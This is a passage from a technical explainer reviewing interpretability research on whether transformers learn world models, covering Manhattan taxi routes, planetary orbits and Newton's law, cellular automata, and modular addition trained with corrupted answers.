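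The network seems to rely on its earlier positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the past positions from rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could locate the taxi only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. When they kept the last six positions, they could locate it 91.7% of the time.

To decide which way to go, the network uses the bearing of the destination as well as a map. It encodes this bearing in a pair of directions in its activations, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed the compass, over 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

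### How a model with a good map leaves the road

The network has to fit thousands of intersection vectors into activations with 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation between the vectors lies in only 244 dimensions. The vectors therefore overlap, which is called superposition. When one intersection is active, others with similar vectors are partly active too. This is harmless as long as the signal for the true position is strong.

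Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Random walks rarely end far from where they began, and the destination in a typical training ride was 9 moves from the start, compared with 32 in the rides used to draw the 2024 map. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the map-drawing rides were at least 60 moves into the ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, but 57.4% of the illegal turns happened in those states. The errors were therefore far from random, so the 2024 control, which altered turns at random, does not rule out the weaker signal as their cause.

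It is unclear exactly why distance weakens the signal. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues kept the route fixed and swapped a nearby destination for a distant one, and the signal weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect the network learned to weaken the signal this way, but they don't know what purpose it serves.

When the true signal is weak, background activity can make a wrong intersection the most active one. The next turn can still be legal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, and 91% of the vectors were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, it still makes a legal turn and can recover the true position from the earlier turns. The median signal strength was 360 in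 the slips from which the network recovered, and the wrong intersection typically had exactly the same legal turns as the true one. In the worst failures the strength was 171, and the two intersections typically had no legal turns in common.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues had earlier treated this kind of grouping as a sign that models learn legal moves instead of positions. The taxi model learns both. A simple explanation for the grouping is that a model can lower its loss by predicting legal turns long before it can tell every intersection apart. In a smaller random-walk model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the groups formed early and the individual intersections became distinct later.

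To test whether the weak signal causes the errors, the researchers added the vector of the true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. When three quarters of turns were forced, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The rest of the network can evidently make good use of a clear position. But the edit supplies the correct position from outside, so it shows what the network could do with better localisation than it achieves alone. Even with this help, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed.

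They also offer a convincing explanation for the poor compression score. In 146 pairs of routes, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The activations contained the correct location, so the disagreement arose later, during the long continuations. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 for destinations at least 61 moves away. Continuations to the distant destinations were typically 85 turns long, so a pair had to get through some 2,500 turns without a disagreement to pass.

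The compression test can also be too lenient. Very early in training, the smaller model scored 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. It scored this high because it accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes.

### Random walks against shortest paths

The most important result about the quality of training data comes from running the same measurements on other models. Two of these models, both smaller and trained on the random walks, come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). One learned only to predict the next turn. The other also learned to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next turn, a method Teoh and colleagues call NextLat.

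| Training routes | Layers × width | Distinct training tokens | Passes over the data | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered by probes | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | 0.12 billion | until it overfitted | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 1.7 billion | 5 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 1 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
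| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 4.7 billion | 6 | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, NextLat | 48 × 384 | 4.7 billion | 6 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Model size cannot explain the gap. The shortest-path model is much smaller than the large random-walk model, but the noisy shortest-path model has the same architecture as the large random-walk model and still reaches only 17.1%. The small random-walk models have roughly as many parameters as the shortest-path model and match the large one on decoding. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap either, since the noisy shortest-path model processed 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, and the large random-walk model processed 4.7 billion.

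The number of different routes might explain some of it. The random-walk set has nearly three times as many distinct tokens as the noisy set and about 39 times as many as the shortest-path set. Its starting points are also spread evenly across the city, whereas the other routes follow demand for taxis, so some intersections probably appear rarely in those sets. None of these comparisons changes the type of route while holding the amount or coverage of the data fixed.

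The shortest-path model still contains information about where the taxi is, despite the 12.7% figure, which comes from comparing averages and counts only intersections that pass a high bar. In a separate experiment on that model, Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi's position with 92.3% accuracy using a trained linear probe and 53.9% using averages. The probe's vectors were worse for moving the taxi, though, with 20.5% success against 35.5% for the averages. The position information is harder to read and has much less influence on the next turn. The model's goal compass works fairly well, with a typical error of 26 degrees compared with 18 for the large random-walk model.

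This fits what each kind of route requires. Someone who always takes the shortest path can do well with a good sense of direction and some knowledge of common routes. After random turns, predicting which turns are possible next requires knowing the current intersection. Shortest routes also never include detours, so the training loss doesn't constrain how the model continues after a forced wrong turn. Vafa made a similar point about Othello, where random players reveal more of the rules because they make bad moves that champions avoid.

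In a smaller experiment, *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the same 124-million-parameter architecture on a million small grids each. The names of the squares changed from grid to grid, so the models had to work out each map from a walk in the prompt instead of storing it in their weights. A model trained to continue random walks on 4 × 4 grids predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5 × 5 grids. A model trained to find shortest paths solved every problem of the type it had practised, but only 3.6% of problems that crossed a 5 × 5 grid from edge to edge.

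The two models also worked differently. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations for all past directions from a given layer onwards. When the erasure began at layer 8 or later, it no longer affected the random-walk model's ability to complete a loop, so by then the model had stored the result of the moves elsewhere. The shortest-path model continued to depend on the directions through all 12 layers. Further training with random walks in the prompt helped it on larger grids but did not remove this dependence. The comparison is confounded because the models differed in task as well as training data. The shortest-path model had to plan a route and received no training signal for predicting the walk itself.

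The training objective also matters, though apparently less than the routes. NextLat improved the recovery of streets from 81.9% to 94.8% in a model of the same size, and more than halved the share of steps at which a wrong intersection was most active. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the Manhattan routes when models are trained to predict several turns at once. Neither result shows whether a better objective could make up for training only on shortest paths.

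### What remains of the 2024 verdict

The random-walk model still fails to meet Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, which considers only a model's outputs. Beckmann and colleagues obtained almost the same compression score and do not dispute that the model makes illegal turns. They refute the stronger claim that the model's implicit map is incoherent. The map is good, but the model sometimes loses track of its location, mostly in situations that almost never appeared in its training data.

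The original conclusion about the two shortest-path models mostly holds, and the new measurements support it better than the compression and distinction scores did. This matters because shortest paths are closer to the data a company would collect from real trips. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The researchers originally imagined training a model on routes through an unmapped city and recovering the map from the model. The method that found Manhattan's street map in the random-walk model cannot do this yet, because it averages the activations at each intersection, which requires knowing where the taxi is at every step. For an unmapped city, researchers would have to find the intersections in the activations without labels or reconstruct the map from the model's routes, which include many false streets.

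## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A planet's orbit has two correct descriptions. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. The same law also explains the motion of tides, cannonballs and satellites. For a single planet and its star, the two descriptions give the same predictions, so a network that predicts orbits well may have learned either of them, or neither.

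In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity. A 2026 reply traced the failure to how the network's input represented positions and how much of the past it included.

### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated solar system has one to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues chose orbit shapes that resemble those of known planets around other stars, and gave the stars masses between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's. They left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny compared with the star's.

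Each sequence starts with a token for the time between observations, either a week or six months, followed by the positions of the star and planets at 1,000 observations. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and made each bin a token. This worked better than feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

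On new orbits, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A high R² is easy to reach here because many of the planets move little between observations. Going by the published errors, a program that just repeated a planet's last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average. When predicting one step ahead, the network had a mean squared error about 6,000 times lower than that program's. At 100 steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times lower.

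### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned with what they call an inductive bias probe, the adaptation test described in the first section. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it changes the network's weights.

The method is simplest when the number of states is finite. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence $x$ leads to. The researchers give every state an answer of 0 or 1 at random, so sequences that lead to the same state always share an answer. They fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 sequences with these answers, then record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times, each time with new random answers and a fresh copy of the original network. Because the answers are random, a state missing from the examples has no correct answer, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It measures which sequences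 get the same prediction:

$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\}\;\big|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $\hat m_D(X)$ is the prediction for a sequence $X$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when two predictions match and 0 when they don't. R-IB is high if the network gives matching predictions for sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB is high if it gives different predictions for sequences that lead to different states. A high score on just one of them is easy to get, since a network that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB, and one that answered at random would do well on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect.

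### The line and Othello

Vafa and colleagues used this version of the probe on Othello and on a line of five positions with the same rules as the walker in the first section. They compared five architectures: transformers, the older plain recurrent network and LSTM, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. All but the transformers carry a running summary of the sequence. Each cell in the table gives the score of an untrained network, then that of one already trained on next-token prediction.

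| | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

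On the line, every trained network's top prediction was always legal, but none scored perfectly on the probe, and the transformer did worst. Peter Chang, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the bias towards the true state was fairly good with two or three positions and weakened as the researchers added more positions.

Training on millions of Othello games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so by this measure an untrained network is at least as good. This is hard to reconcile with the accurate board that other researchers read and edited in Othello-GPT. It also conflicts with another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained the networks to answer questions about the board. On the question of which colour has more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, and the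 untrained one 75.4%.

The design of the Othello probe may explain some of the conflict. The probe assigns random answers to whole boards, so two boards that differ by one disc are as unrelated as any other pair. A network that represents the board square by square would naturally give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents every board perfectly. The probe also used only 210 openings of ten moves each, all leading to the same final board. Vafa and colleagues had a good reason for this, since otherwise a network could score well just by noticing that two games contain the same moves in a different order, but the scores therefore cover a tiny part of the game. The low R-IB is harder to explain this way. It suggests that after fine-tuning, the transformer's answers depended partly on the order of the moves and not just on the board.

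Vafa and colleagues also argue that networks with better probe scores learn new tasks about the board more successfully. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report "unsigned" correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on three such tasks. Correlations calculated from the scores in their tables have the same size but are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. This remains true without the untrained recurrent network, whose ratio is extreme. The published data therefore don't support using the ratio to predict how well a network will adapt.

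Their finding about legal moves is more convincing. They split the pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. On the line, the transformer's D-IB was 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the rest. In Othello, the figures were 0.458 and 0.625. All five architectures had more trouble telling apart states with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to predict the whole Othello board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the right legal moves. The taxi network grouped intersections in a similar way, although it could also tell them apart.

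### Force predictions and five formulas

Two planets almost never share exactly the same state, so for orbits the probe compares how far apart the predictions are:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

This number is close to zero if the network gives two orbits similar predictions whatever task it has just learned. Vafa and colleagues compared it with the same number for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The state consists of six values: the two masses, and two coordinates each for relative position and velocity. In each of the 100 small tasks, the correct output was a different weighted sum of these values. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

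This comparison favours the oracle, because a planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but also needs more force to accelerate, and the two effects cancel out. The network therefore could not have learned the mass from its data, whereas the oracle received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. They also gave that network two answers from each test orbit during fine-tuning, but the results were still poor.

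They then fine-tuned the original network to predict the force itself on the orbits of our own solar system. Given the true force at 1% of the points, it predicted the rest badly. Mass can't explain this failure, because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was one. The oracle also contained no physics, but it did well by predicting each force from the two most similar states with known forces. So a model could do well on the test by treating nearby states as similar, without knowing the law of gravity beforehand.

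For the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. In the formulas, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the bodies and $r$ is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
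|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same search program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

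Vafa and colleagues overstate the result when they say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, whose predictions could not depend on which sample a point would end up in. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and the search program fitted the errors in a different way each time. The result still shows that the network failed to predict the force.

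Large language models did little better in a small version of this test, which covered only five solar systems. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that the quantity was a force. Most of the models' predictions of its strength at the other 440 points were poor.

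### What fine-tuning does to the network

A poor result after fine-tuning could mean that the network never had the information or that fine-tuning destroyed it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for the second explanation. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On simulations with settings outside the training range, the probe's readings followed the inverse-square law. In tests of this kind, the correlation with the true values could exceed 0.90, but it could drop to about 0.05 with methods that adapt the network. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. The network stopped using quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

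Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had not learned to predict the next state in a supernova simulation. Their linear probe failed to recover the physical quantity, as it should have, but the fine-tuned networks predicted it well, presumably because they had learned it during fine-tuning.

This result weakens the claim that the orbit network contains nothing like Newton's law. But it doesn't show that the network uses the force, which is the usual weakness of probes. Both findings can be right, because the force may be present in the activations while fine-tuning on a few examples makes no use of it. That failure would still matter to someone who wants to adapt the network to new physics problems, even if a probe can read the force from the activations.

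### Seven thousand unordered tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the training setup, starting with the tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but the network begins with an unrelated random vector for each, as a language model does for two different words. The network has to learn from the data that the bins are neighbours.

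The network that Vafa and colleagues released had only partly learned which coordinate each bin represents. The best linear function for predicting a bin's true coordinate from its vector had an R² of 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using these vectors, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, which preserved the planet's rough location but lost the detail within each quarter of the circle.

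They studied the problem in smaller transformers trained on simple waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the learned map roughly followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually stopped helping much, but cutting the number of bins to 128 made the map much better. Using too few bins makes each one so wide that predictions become imprecise, so the best number is somewhere between too few and too many.

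Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a deal breaker. They argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without representing distances. But the probe tested only the vectors that enter the network, and the network predicted positions too accurately to have no information about distances, so later layers must recover it. The poor map is still consistent with the network's failure on the force test, where the oracle succeeded just by treating nearby states as similar.

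Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, feeding in the coordinates as numbers, and got worse results. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network generates an orbit, since each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Tokens limit this because every prediction has to land in one of the bins. Without tokens, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew away.

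Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. The network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, much like those it produces itself. With a moderate amount of noise, which worked best, networks that used plain coordinates beat networks that used tokens at every dataset size. When trained without noise, the coordinate networks could do worse than the token networks on large datasets, which explains the earlier result.

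### Two past positions or a hundred

Even the networks with plain coordinates did not represent the force precisely by default. Whether they did depended on the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can take as input. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first set was the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. The second was the force and its two components.

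With a context of 100 past positions, the probes recovered the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results.

Newton's second law explains why two positions favour the force. Acceleration is force divided by mass, $F/m$. Over a short time $\Delta t$, the planet's next and previous positions are approximately

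$$r(t\pm\Delta t)\approx r(t)\pm\Delta t\,v(t)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2\,\frac{F}{m}.$$

Adding the two versions removes the velocity $v$ and leaves

$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+\Delta t^2\,\frac{F}{m}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line. The network can get them directly from its two inputs, so it only has to work out the last term.

A planet is moving on a circle of radius 1, and the time step is $\Delta t=0.2$, as in these simulations. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would put it at (1.0199, 0.1987). The last term adds the force, which moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so including the force reduces the error from about 0.04 to 0.0001.

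The formula becomes inaccurate when the force changes a lot within one step. On the tightest and most elongated orbits in the data, the planet passes so close to the sun that the formula would move it four times the orbit's length in one step. The network must compute something more complicated there.

With 100 past positions, the network can find the ellipse and continue along it, which is easier than working out the force at each step because an ellipse has only a few parameters and every position helps to determine them. Liu and colleagues found that predictions were also better with longer contexts, especially far ahead, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

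The ellipse is therefore not a spurious regularity in this data, because it is exactly right for every orbit the network saw and for any other orbit of a lone planet. Vafa and colleagues generated the positions from the ellipse itself, by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. The ellipse would fail, though Newton's law would still hold, if a second large planet pulled on the first or a spacecraft fired its engine.

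In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this to people predicting the flight of a ball without knowing any physics. They probably extend a curve, which he considers just as accurate as solving Newton's equations and far more efficient.

### How much was built in

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that the assumptions built into the network need not contain much about the law it is supposed to learn. This is true of plain coordinates and noise, which would suit almost any moving object, but much less true of a context length of two. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's law relates each position to the two before it. A researcher studying an unknown system wouldn't know which length to choose, and if they tried several and kept the one with the lowest prediction error, they would end up with the ellipse.

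The simulation was also simpler than the original. Every star had the same mass and was always at the origin, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, stars differ in mass, and the network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly a star pulls from how sharply the planet's path bends. A context of two positions would therefore fail there, although a slightly longer one might work.

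The probe result is also less surprising than it seems. Rearranging the update formula gives the force as a simple sum of the two inputs and the correct next position, divided by $\Delta t^2$. Wherever the formula holds, a network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something very close to the force. By the criteria in the first section, the force barely counts as an emergent representation, because the task requires it.

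The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance, since nothing in its design specified an inverse-square law. That is a real discovery, though a smaller one than finding that motion follows from forces. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they could detect it with linear probes only because they knew what to look for.

They speculate that a network with the force would also cope better with situations unlike its training data. Vafa's comparison of Kepler and Newton in the MIT article centers on such situations. The two predicted orbits about equally well, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks. A direct test would be to add a second planet or a push from outside and check whether the two-position network handles it better. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of video models that show objects swinging from a moving support, similarly counts a law as learned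 if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the model.

### Local rules in cellular automata

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested similar ideas on grids of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and how many of its eight neighbours are black. There are 262,144 such rules, including the Game of Life. The networks saw eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and had to predict the next eight without a single wrong cell. Ziming Liu is also an author of the reply on orbits, so this study isn't independent confirmation.

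Guo and Liu's Game of Life experiments do support the point about space. A small transformer that received the cells as one long line, with a common way of encoding their order, completed 39.1% of sequences correctly. The same transformer completed all of them when Guo and Liu encoded rows and columns separately, but so did a version that learned its own position codes. A network can therefore learn which cells are neighbours, as the orbit network partly learned which bins were, but it succeeds more reliably when given this information.

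Guo and Liu also use the term "temporal locality", but in the orbit study it means hiding the distant past, while they store each observed situation together with what followed it. Their network still sees all eight frames. It needs them because the rule is new each time and can only be inferred from the history, so the study doesn't support the case for a short context. Giving each cell its neighbourhood from the previous frame raised a small transformer's success on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%.

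Another of their experiments helps explain why orbit networks can do without the force. They trained a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually cleans it up, on billiards and on the Game of Life. They had it generate future frames either all together or one after another. The success rates for billiards were nearly the same, at 99.2% and 100% respectively. For the Game of Life, the model succeeded 42.2% of the time when it generated the frames together and 99.9% when it finished each frame before starting the next. A freely moving ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity, much as a planet's follows from its ellipse. The Game of Life has no such shortcut, so the model has to apply the local rule at every step.

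## Arithmetic with wrong answers in the training data

The networks that learned orbits and cellular automata were trained only on correct examples. Real training data contain mistakes, and a network can lower its training loss by learning those too. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this because experimenters know the true rule. If they replace some answers with random numbers, no rule produces those answers, so a network that reproduces them must have memorised them. Its accuracy on new sums shows separately whether it has learned to add.

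### Modular addition and grokking

Most of these experiments use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 90 + 10 = 3. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Experimenters train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, much as the orbit network received its bins, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3.

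Networks trained on such tables often show grokking, or delayed generalisation. At first the network gets every training sum right but can only guess at new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rises suddenly to almost 100%. Anyone who stopped the training before this rise would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

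### When 35% of the answers are wrong

*To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when some training answers are wrong. Its main experiments used small networks, not transformers, with two layers of weights and 500 neurons between them. The networks were trained on half of the table for modulus 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random numbers.

The researchers also varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up.

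| Weight decay | Accuracy on new sums | Response to the corrupted training sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | gives the wrong answers it was trained on |
| 5 | near 100% | gives some of the wrong answers and corrects others |
| 15 | near 100% | gives the true answers |
| 20 | reaches 100%, then falls to chance | ends up guessing |

With no weight decay, the network learned both the rule and the wrong answers. With a weight decay of 15, its training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of training answers that were correct. It gave the correct answers to the other 35%, though it had never seen them in training. Judged by training accuracy alone, this network would look worse than the one without weight decay. With a weight decay of 20, the weights eventually shrank to almost nothing and the network lost the rule it had learned.

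With weight decay, the network first memorised the wrong answers and reached high accuracy on both the training sums and the new ones. It then unlearned the wrong answers, and its training accuracy dropped suddenly.

When the training set had too few correct examples, because it covered too little of the addition table or contained too many wrong answers, the network memorised all the training answers and could only guess at new sums.

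Half the table is about 4,700 sums, and 35% of them, or about 1,650, have wrong answers. Recording a random choice from 97 numbers takes $\log_2 97\approx 6.6$ bits, so the wrong answers take about 10,900 bits. Recording which sums are wrong takes roughly another 4,400 bits, for a total of about 15,300. Without the rule, a network would have to store all 4,700 answers, or about 31,000 bits, so learning the rule cuts the required storage by about half. The network has 145,500 weights, so it needs only about a tenth of a bit per weight to store the exceptions. The run without weight decay shows that it had enough capacity to do so.

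### Finding and removing the memorising neurons

To tell the two kinds of neuron apart, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rule has a known solution in this type of network. Call the two numbers $m$ and $n$, the modulus $p$ and a possible answer $q$. Each neuron turns $m$ into a point on a wave and $n$ into a point on another wave of the same frequency, adds the two values and squares the total. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, and the product of two cosines contains a cosine of $m+n$. The neuron's output weights form a third wave, in $q$. Write $s$ for $m+n-q$ and $\omega_k$ for the frequency of neuron $k$, which is a whole multiple of $2\pi/p$. With $N$ neurons, the score for answer $q$ is approximately

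$$\text{score}(q)\approx\frac{\cos(\omega_1 s)+\cos(\omega_2 s)+\dots+\cos(\omega_N s)}{N}.$$

For the right answer, $s$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, the cosines differ and mostly cancel out.

A neuron that helps to compute the rule should therefore have weights that look like a single wave. Doshi and colleagues measured this with the inverse participation ratio. They split a neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform, and for strengths $\tilde u_j$ they calculated

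$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^2\right)^2}.$$

The ratio is lowest, at $1/p$, when all frequencies are equally strong, and it rises as the weights come closer to a single wave. In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

Doshi and colleagues then pruned this network one neuron at a time. When they started with the neurons that had the lowest ratios, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still got the new sums and the uncorrupted training sums right. When they started with the highest ratios, accuracy on new sums fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong answers. This is strong evidence that low-ratio and high-ratio neurons have different functions, because each kind of pruning damaged one ability and mostly preserved the other.

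The groups also compete. For a corrupted sum, the network's output scores had two peaks, one at the wrong answer and one at the true answer. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong answer was higher. With a weight decay of 5, the peaks were about equal, and removing the wave-like neurons made the network give more of the wrong answers. With a weight decay of 15, the network had hardly any memorising neurons left.

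Other common training methods can have a similar effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also turned memorising neurons into wave-like ones. The rule survives the loss of any one neuron because several can share a frequency, whereas a memorised answer may not survive. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence.

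These results depend on the training set-up. Doshi and colleagues mostly trained their networks to minimise squared error rather than the cross-entropy loss that language models use. With cross-entropy, the networks were more sensitive to wrong answers and corrected them only within a narrow range of weight decay. In a smaller test on one-layer transformers, more weight decay again helped the models learn the rule, but dropout mostly didn't help.

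### Wrong sums in a transformer

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary addition, using 40,000 problems that each added two four-digit numbers, written digit by digit. They gave 5% of the problems a wrong answer that differed from the correct answer in every digit.

The transformer learned the rule before it memorised the wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct first digit for almost all the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers instead. By the end of training, it had memorised nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right.

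This is the opposite of grokking, where memorisation comes first. The way the numbers are written probably explains much of the difference. In digit-by-digit addition, a network can make a good guess at the first digit of the answer by adding the first digits of the two numbers. In modular addition with unrelated symbols, a partly learned rule helps little. Du and colleagues don't claim that the rule always comes first.

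They then tested whether the trained transformer produces a memorised wrong answer by recognising the sum and skipping the addition. They applied the network's output layer to its activations at earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Just before the last layer, the top prediction was the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The transformer had apparently been working towards the true answer before replacing it with the memorised one.

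The transformer could have reached the 50% figure without finishing the addition, because adding only the first digits and ignoring any carry would also give the right first digit about half the time. In a simpler and more convincing test, Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of the answer to a corrupted sum, and the transformer completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly. So it could still add those numbers, even though it had memorised a false answer for them.

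Du and colleagues used a task with a clearer intermediate step to test whether memorisation depends on the correct computation. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about people and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question like this, the network has to identify Adam's mentor. It could memorise a wrong answer without doing so, by linking that answer directly to the question.

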